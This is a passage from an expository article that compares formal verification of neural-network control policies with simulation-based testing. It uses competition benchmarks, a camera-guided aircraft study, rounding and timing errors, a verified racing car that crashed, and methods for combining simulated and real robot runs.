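Uniform sampling would hardly test the starts with the smallest margins. Those within 0.01 of the limit make up about 2e-8 of the initial set, so a million random starts have only a 2% chance of including one. The bound of 3.0e-6 would still be valid, but it would be based almost entirely on starts with larger margins. Four more runs would test the smallest-margin starts directly, beginning at the nearest position with both velocity components at maximum magnitude, one run for each combination of signs.

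A tester can combine the partial proof with simulation by sampling only from the three quarters of the set that JuliaReach could not verify. If a million runs from there all succeed, the failure probability for the whole set is at most 0.75 × 3.0e-6, or 2.2e-6. The improvement is small because the proof covers only a quarter of the starts. The verified starts are also the slow ones, which were least in doubt.

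### Navigation: training a policy to be provable

The navigation benchmark compares two policies for the same task. A robot starts at rest in a square 0.2 wide around the point (3, 3). After 6 seconds it must be in a goal square around the origin, and it must avoid an obstacle directly between the two squares. Both policies have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. For the other, the developers represented the uncertainty about each training state as a set and updated the weights using the whole set instead of a single point.

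CORA proves the claim for both policies, but it is about 180 times faster for the robustly trained one. It has to split the initial set repeatedly for the ordinary policy. CROWN-Reach uses 640 boxes for the ordinary policy and 25 for the robust one. JuliaReach can verify only the robust policy. NNV, a fifth tool that did not return in 2026, could also verify only the robust policy in 2025.

A million simulated runs would not distinguish these policies, because CORA has proved that every run of either one succeeds. Both would get the same upper bound of 3.0e-6 on the probability of failure. This bound is fairly informative here because only two variables differ between starts, so a square failure set could be at most 0.00035 wide.

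The robust training therefore made the policy easier to verify without changing the test result. Training on sets tends to favour networks whose outputs vary little over a small set of inputs, and enclosures stay tight for such networks. Developers who want a proof may benefit from planning for it before training. But this evidence comes from a single pair of policies, and Sasaki and colleagues do not compare the two in other respects, such as how directly they reach the goal.

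### Airplane and double pendulum: refuted by one run

For the airplane, three velocity components and three orientation angles each start between 0 and 1. Its sideways position and its angles must stay between −1 and 1 for 2 seconds. JuliaReach simulates the airplane from the initial state where all six variables equal 1, and the sideways position leaves the allowed range within 0.7 seconds. JuliaReach then computes guaranteed bounds on this one run to rule out simulation error. The refutation takes 1.9 seconds of computing time in total.

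The double pendulum has two links, whose angles and angular velocities all start between 1.0 and 1.3. One of its policies has to keep all four variables between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds. JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach each show that the policy fails, using a run that starts with every variable at 1.3.

The benchmark calls this policy "more robust". CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach prove the claim for its "less robust" counterpart, but that claim, although it covers a full second, only requires the policy to stay between −1.7 and 2. Because the requirements differ, the verdicts do not show which policy is better.

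Some of a million simulated runs might have failed on these problems. Sasaki and colleagues do not report what share of the initial states fail, but failures are probably not very rare, because CORA, which searches with random runs, found a violation of each claim within seven seconds.

If failures were rare, the corner run would be much more useful than uniform sampling. Suppose the airplane failed only when all six variables started in the top tenth of their ranges. The failure probability would be one in a million, and a million uniformly sampled runs would have a 37% chance of finding no failures. A six-dimensional box has only 64 corners, so simulating all of them takes little compute. Random runs are still needed because corner runs would miss a failure set in the interior, such as the battery window in the circle example.

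### How small the verified problems are

The networks in the competition have fewer than a thousand neurons, at most five hidden layers, and no more than 12 inputs and nine outputs. The quadrotor policy has about 9,300 trainable parameters and the docking policy about 68,000.

Many of the initial sets are small too. Covering an area of 10 by 10 units, with every heading and all speeds up to 1.5, would take 3.8 billion boxes the size of the unicycle's initial set. JuliaReach needs 7 seconds for that set, so at the same rate all the boxes would take about 850 years of computation.

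The verdicts have barely changed since 2025, when the benchmarks and hardware were the same as in 2026. In 2025, CORA took 30 seconds for the quadrotor, 423 seconds for the ordinary navigation policy and 2.0 seconds for the robust one. The largest change in 2026 came from a rewrite of JuliaReach's software, which cut the time for the double pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14. The returning tools verified only one more problem in 2025 than in 2024.

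We can learn little from these results about progress in the field as a whole, because only two of the 23 problems are still open. Sasaki and colleagues kept the benchmarks the same so that results could be compared across years, and they call for larger networks and more complex systems in future editions.

Marzari and colleagues consider the lack of standard benchmarks for multi-step verification an open problem and scalability the main bottleneck. The comparisons in their survey cover single decisions. One small task, based on an aircraft collision avoidance system, is to map the region of inputs for which the network makes an unsafe choice. An exact method maps the whole region in 6,352 seconds. A sound approximation called PREMAP covers 90.8% of it in 13 seconds. RF-ProVe, a probabilistic method, gives up soundness to run about 40 times faster than PREMAP. It covers 90.5% of the region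 in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

Manganaris and colleagues report that many verification tools handle only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks, in which data passes once from layer to layer. Many of the most capable current robot policies are instead transformers, which weigh the parts of a long input against one another, or diffusion models, which produce an action by removing noise in steps. Manganaris and colleagues describe the work on verifying such networks as initial efforts. Marzari and colleagues add that a transformer's calculations lack the piecewise-linear structure that many verifiers rely on, and that its input can be a history of varying length.

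Testers of a policy such as π0.5, the robot-arm model described earlier, can therefore usually rely only on runs. Camera images add a further difficulty for networks of any size. A verifier needs a formula for everything in the control loop, and no simple formula gives the image a camera will record from a given position. A colour image of 360 by 200 pixels also has 216,000 numbers, compared with at most 12 inputs in the competition.

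### When simulation takes longer

Simulation does not always take less computation than formal tools when a policy uses images. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) studies an aircraft that steers along a runway using a camera on its right wing. A neural network takes images of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. The aircraft fails if it gets 10 metres or more from the centreline. The only state variables that matter are the distance from the centreline, the position along the runway and the heading.

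Chakraborty and Bansal looked for every start that leads to failure:

1. They laid a grid with 101 values of each variable, or just over a million states.
2. For each state, they rendered the camera image in a flight simulator and recorded the policy's command.
3. From these commands, they worked backwards in time to calculate how close to the edge of the runway the aircraft would get from each state.

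The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours. Simulating a run from each grid state would take an estimated 67.5 days, at 6 seconds per run. Most of the difference arises because a simulated run needs a new image at every step, while the grid method needs only one image per state.

The estimate corresponds to about 970,000 runs, roughly one per grid state, although the paper reports about 100,000. Doing 970,000 runs would take about as much computation as the million-run test used throughout this comparison.

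One failure occurs when the network mistakes a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline. Covering the marking in the image kept the aircraft on the runway. At night the marking is too dark to cause this error, so the same start succeeds. But some starts near the left edge fail only at night, because the network cannot detect the centreline properly.

A random search needed an average of 145 runs to find the marking failure once, which takes less than 15 minutes at 6 seconds per run. Chakraborty and Bansal present the number of runs as a weakness of simulation, but in 6.5 hours a tester could complete 3,900 random runs and see the failure about 27 times. Random runs are therefore a faster way to discover this failure, though mapping all the starts that lead to failure takes less time with the grid. Such maps let Chakraborty and Bansal compare day with night directly and pick out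 starts where the verdict changed.

The map is an approximation rather than a proof, because the method does not bound what the policy does between grid states. Computation time also grows as variables are added. In a second study, the grid for an indoor robot with five state variables had about 24 million states and took 6.5 days to compute. Simulating a run from each state would have taken an estimated 11,000 days, extrapolated from ten runs. A sixth variable with 21 grid values would multiply the number of images by 21 and extend the grid computation to about 136 days.

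## What the simulator and the proof assume about the real system

The runway study found failures of an aircraft in a flight simulator, and a real aircraft might fail from other starting states. Every count and proof described so far likewise applies only to a model. To apply a simulation result to a real machine, a tester has to assume that the equations of motion describe the machine, that the computer solves them correctly, that the controller senses and acts at the modeled times, and that the machine starts inside the initial set. A proof needs the same assumptions, except that a sound verification tool bounds its own numerical errors.

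### Rounding and step errors

Euler's method, the simplest way to solve an equation of motion on a computer, calculates the rate of change at the current state and uses that rate for a short time step. The true rate changes during the step, so every step adds a small error, and rounding adds another.

Either error can produce a wrong verdict on the circle. A trajectory that starts 8.5e-8 from π reaches the goal at t = 19.97, just before the horizon of 20. With Euler steps of 0.01, the simulated trajectory arrives at about t = 20.04, so the simulator reports a failure. The simulator's failure set is about 7% wider than the true one.

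Rounding can also freeze simulated points that start farther from π than the nearest stored angle. A start 1e-14 from π should reach the goal at about t = 36, well before a horizon of 50. In the simulation it never moves, because an Euler step of 0.01 should change the angle by only 1e-16, less than half the gap of 4.4e-16 between neighbouring stored numbers. The same happens to every start within 2.2e-14 of π, a region almost three million times as wide as the true failure set for this horizon. Shorter steps make this worse because a step of 0.001 should move the point only a tenth as far.

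A search for the longest arrival time would find such starts and wrongly report them as failures. A programmer can avoid the problem by storing the distance from π instead of the angle, because floating-point numbers are much denser near zero.

Validated simulation replaces each computed state with an interval or box that is certain to contain the true state. In each step, the tool finds a rough box, in the same way as for enclosures, and uses it to bound the local truncation error. *Control of nonlinear switched systems based on validated simulation* (2016) defines this error as the distance between the true and computed solutions after one step. To allow for rounding, the tool rounds the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up.

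For the start that got stuck, validated Euler steps in double precision give the verdict "unknown" instead of a false "failed". The interval's upper end stays where it is because rounding up cancels its tiny movement, while the lower end moves towards 0. At t = 50 the interval contains both the start and part of the goal set. With 30 digits instead of 16, a good validated simulator could follow the run to the goal.

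Validated simulation can also fail. *Monitoring Temporal Properties using Interval Analysis* (2016) gives the example of the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic model. CAPD, a library for validated simulation, fails on this system after 25 time units because its enclosure becomes too wide. That failure alerts the user to the problem, whereas an ordinary solver may compute a wrong trajectory without warning.

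The 2026 competition also offers discrete-time versions of its benchmarks, which Sasaki and colleagues obtain with Euler steps. A proof for such a version applies to the continuous system only if someone also bounds the error from those steps.

Rounding inside the network can invalidate a proof too. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents inputs that show that two network verifiers are unsound. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that even a correct bound on the network's exact output may not hold for the deployed network, because the deployed network's output depends on the precision and order of its additions. They built networks that detect these features and change their behaviour in response, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them.

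An ordinary network has no such trap, so its rounding errors act like a small disturbance. On the circle, a constant error of 2e-7 in the command would move the rest point by 2e-7, enough that the new failure set would not overlap the old one. The failure probability would hardly change, and all starts with |θ| ≤ 3 would still reach the goal on time. Such small errors can make a list of failing starts wrong without invalidating a proof that has ample margin.

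### Held and continuous commands

In the competition's single-pendulum benchmark, the tools reach opposite results because their timing assumptions differ. The pendulum starts between 1.0 and 1.175 radians from upright, with an angular velocity between 0 and 0.2. The claim is that its angle stays between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each prove the claim in less than five seconds. immrax refutes it in 0.03 seconds with a run from the highest initial angle and velocity, in which the angle is still above 1 radian after half a second.

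The three proofs and immrax's refutation can all be correct, because they rest on different assumptions about timing. The first three tools assume that the controller reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its torque until the next reading, as the benchmark specifies. immrax assumes that the torque changes continuously with the state. The first assumption is more realistic, because digital controllers work that way. But the refutation still matters to an engineer, because it suggests that a small change in timing could make the real pendulum miss the deadline.

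On the circle, holding a command can make a point arrive sooner. If the policy −sin θ updates its command every 0.5 time units, a point that starts at π/2 arrives at t = 2.4, compared with 3.0 under continuous updates. This is because the push weakens as the point approaches 0, and a held command keeps its earlier strength until the next update. With a deadline of 2.7, this start would pass only with held commands.

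Near π the effect is the opposite. The push grows as the point moves away from π, so a held command is too weak, and the failure set for the horizon of 20 extends 1.1e-6 on each side of π instead of 8.2e-8. If the policy updates less often than every 2 time units, a point near 0 overshoots 0 by more at each step. A simulator with the wrong update period can therefore wrongly predict success from some starts and failure from others.

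### Starting inside the initial set

A real machine's starting state is known only through its sensors. If the unicycle benchmark uses metres, for example, its proof covers only starting speeds between 1.50 and 1.51 metres per second. A speedometer with an error of 0.02 metres per second could not confirm that the machine started in that range.

An operator can allow for sensor error by leaving a margin. If the angle sensor on the circle is accurate to within 0.01, a reading between −2.99 and 2.99 guarantees that the true angle satisfies |θ| ≤ 3, so the proof applies. A statistical bound also requires the initial states in deployment to follow the sampling distribution, which a single reading cannot confirm.

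### A verified car that crashed

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) tested on hardware how useful it is to verify a neural network. They trained networks to steer a small racing car, the F1/10, through hallways with right-angled turns. The networks' only input came from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with lasers.

The model of the car has four state variables: two for position, one for speed and one for heading. It omits sideways slip, partly because most verification tools do not support the formula for it, and keeps the throttle constant. A second set of equations gives the length of each laser ray from the car's position and the surrounding walls. The car starts anywhere in a range 20 centimetres wide in the middle of the hallway and drives for 7 seconds, through the first turn. The claim is that the car never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall.

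A full scan has 1,081 rays, but the verification tool Verisig could handle only about 40. The hardware tests used 12 networks with 21 rays each. Verisig proved the claim for seven of them, ran out of time on four and crashed on one. Each network then drove the real car ten times in the unmodified hallway and ten times with most reflective surfaces covered. The table groups the published results by verdict. A run counts as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

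| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Seven verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Two of the verified networks crashed in 18 of their 20 runs in the unmodified hallway. If the model were exact, none of the verified networks could have hit a wall. Ivanov and colleagues traced the crashes to the LiDAR. When a wall's surface reflects a ray away, the sensor reports open space.

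When the surfaces were covered, about 90% of runs were safe whether or not the network had been verified. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving in this setting, but their counts do not show that verified networks drove more safely than unverified ones. The training algorithm made more difference. In the unmodified hallway, networks trained with TD3 were safe in 54 of 60 runs, and those trained with the older DDPG in 22 of 60.

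Once the researchers knew the cause, they could reproduce the crashes in simulation by randomly removing five rays near the turn. Four of the networks were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of these simulated runs, and in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten runs on the real car in the unmodified hallway. A million simulated runs without missing rays would not have revealed the problem, and neither did the proofs. The researchers still could not fix it, because the training algorithms they tried did not produce a network that could handle missing rays.

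A simulator can also be closer to reality than the model used in a proof. Curcio and colleagues flew a real quadrotor with a conventional controller that had a mathematical guarantee, but only for a linear approximation of the drone. The controller failed when a powerful fan blew on the drone, while two neural policies that had passed only statistical verification, in a nonlinear simulator, kept it flying. This result compares a linear model with a nonlinear one more than it compares proof with sampling. On a real cart with a pole, the neural policy trained with sensor and command noise settled after 58 control steps from the nearest start, while the one trained without noise took 770.

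### Adding disturbances to the proof

Defenders of formal verification can reply that a proof need not assume an exact model. It can cover every disturbance up to a stated size. On the circle, replace the equation of motion with

dθ/dt = −sin θ + w, with |w| ≤ d,

where w may change at any time. For starts with |θ| ≤ 3, the latest arrival time is 5.6 without a disturbance, 6.8 with d = 0.05 and 9.0 with d = 0.09. If d exceeds sin 0.1, or 0.0998, a steady disturbance can hold the point just outside the goal set for ever, and the claim is false.

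The disturbance also makes the enclosures larger. Without it, they can shrink towards 0 as the runs converge. With d = 0.05, every sound enclosure must eventually extend at least 0.05 on each side of 0, so it covers at least half of the goal set even before the tool adds its own error. A larger d leaves less room for that error, so the tool has to split the initial set more finely or return "unknown".

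In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) used this approach with a theorem prover. They proved that a car in a single lane never collides with the cars ahead or behind, for trips of any length, even if its reaction time and brake force vary. They also found inconsistencies between the written specification and the simulator supplied with it, so any number of runs in that simulator would have tested a different problem from the specified one.

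The allowed disturbance can be too small to matter. In the unicycle benchmark, the error in the car's acceleration is at most 1e-4. Even if the controller did not correct for it, this error would shift the car by at most 0.005 in 10 seconds, while the goal box is 0.4 wide in its narrower position coordinate. JuliaReach also treats the error as constant throughout a run, so its proof does not cover an error that changes over time.

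Sensor faults are harder to include in a proof than small errors. A lost LiDAR ray can change a reading from 1 metre to the maximum of 5 metres. If any five of the 21 rays may be missing, the proof has to cover 20,349 combinations at every control step. Someone also has to measure the size of the disturbance on the real machine, and a finite number of measurements gives only a statistical bound unless physics sets a limit.

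### Simulated and physical success rates

Another way to test a model is to run the same policies in simulation and on hardware and compare their success rates. Recent studies do this with learned world models, neural networks that predict the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's actions. The policies can then run in generated video, so nobody has to build a simulated scene.

Studies often report close agreement between simulated and real success rates. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the two had a Pearson correlation of 0.983 across six policies, based on 90 sessions per policy. The model received each policy's sequence of actions in advance, so the study did not test how the policies would react to the generated images. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 across 18 policies with 20 real runs each. A success rate near 50% measured over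 20 runs has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so even a perfect simulator would not reach a correlation of 1.

Pearson correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, even if the generated and real success rates on that line differ. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between the two rates across 12 combinations of policy and task. In its fitted line, the generated success rate is 0.82 times the real one plus 10.5 percentage points. On that line, a policy that never succeeds in real runs would score about 11%, and one that fails in 1% of real runs would appear to fail in 8%.

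The line started at 18% before Wang and colleagues added simulated failures to the training data. Successful demonstrations show little of what happens after a missed grasp, and the model sometimes showed the object being lifted anyway. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also found that both world models it tested tended to make tasks easier than they are in reality, although it had only five real runs per task and policy.

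Success rates can also match when the failures differ. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven world models, mostly against conventional simulators, by checking whether the policy failed in the same way and at the same stage of the task. For one of the simulators, the models' rates for each type of failure were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. Even the model that tracked success rates best was poor at predicting which policies failed at which stage.

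Zhang and colleagues also chose pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's success rate was much lower in one scene than in the other, for example because someone had moved a basket. In 95.2% of the tests in that simulator, the world models underestimated the change. A tester who used such a model to map the failure set would misplace the set's boundary or miss it altogether.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

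Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use real runs to correct the simulator's average error. Their method, SureSim, draws n + N starts from the same distribution and simulates the policy from all of them. It then picks n of the starts at random and also runs the policy from those on the real robot. Let Y_i be the real score for start i and f_i the simulated one, both between 0 and 1. The estimate of the real average score is

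(1/n) · Σ (Y_i − f_i) + (1/(n + N)) · Σ f_i,

where the first sum covers the n paired starts and the second covers all the starts. Suppose 60 pairs have an average score of 0.70 on the robot and 0.80 in simulation, and all the simulated runs average 0.78. The estimate is then 0.78 − 0.10, or 0.68. The first term, called the rectifier, cancels the simulator's bias on average, however large that bias is.

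SureSim also calculates a confidence interval that is valid for any number of runs and requires only bounded scores. More simulated runs narrow the interval, but only down to a limit set by how much Y − f, the real score minus the simulated score, varies between pairs. The simulator helps only if Y − f varies less than Y. If real and simulated scores vary equally, the two scores for the same start must have a correlation above 0.5.

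In one experiment, the researchers trained a policy to put a tomato on a plate and tested it on other objects. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 real objects and 700 additional simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real runs alone. The researchers would have needed over 25% more objects to get an interval this narrow from real tests alone.

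For a general-purpose policy whose simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.59, SureSim reduced the number of real tests needed by just over 20%. Without the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation no longer reduced the number of real tests.

These correlations compare individual starts, which is much harder than ranking policies by their average scores. The guarantee also requires the real and simulated starts to come from the same distribution. In these experiments, the additional simulated objects came from a separate collection, which the researchers filtered to resemble the real one, so the validity of the intervals depends on how well the filtering worked.

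*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) reports that SureSim's estimates were less accurate than a plain average of the real runs. That comparison allowed only 20 simulated runs beyond the 30 paired ones, and SureSim is meant for cases with many more. The paper does describe the guaranteed interval as SureSim's main strength.

The savings disappear when failures are rare. Suppose a million simulated runs and 60 real ones all succeed. By the zero-failure bound for 60 runs, a problem missing from the simulator, such as a reflective wall, could still cause failure from up to 4.9% of starts. More simulated runs can't reveal it. Without a proven limit on how far the real system can depart from the model, it still takes about 3,000 real runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the system fails from fewer than 1 in 1,000 starts.
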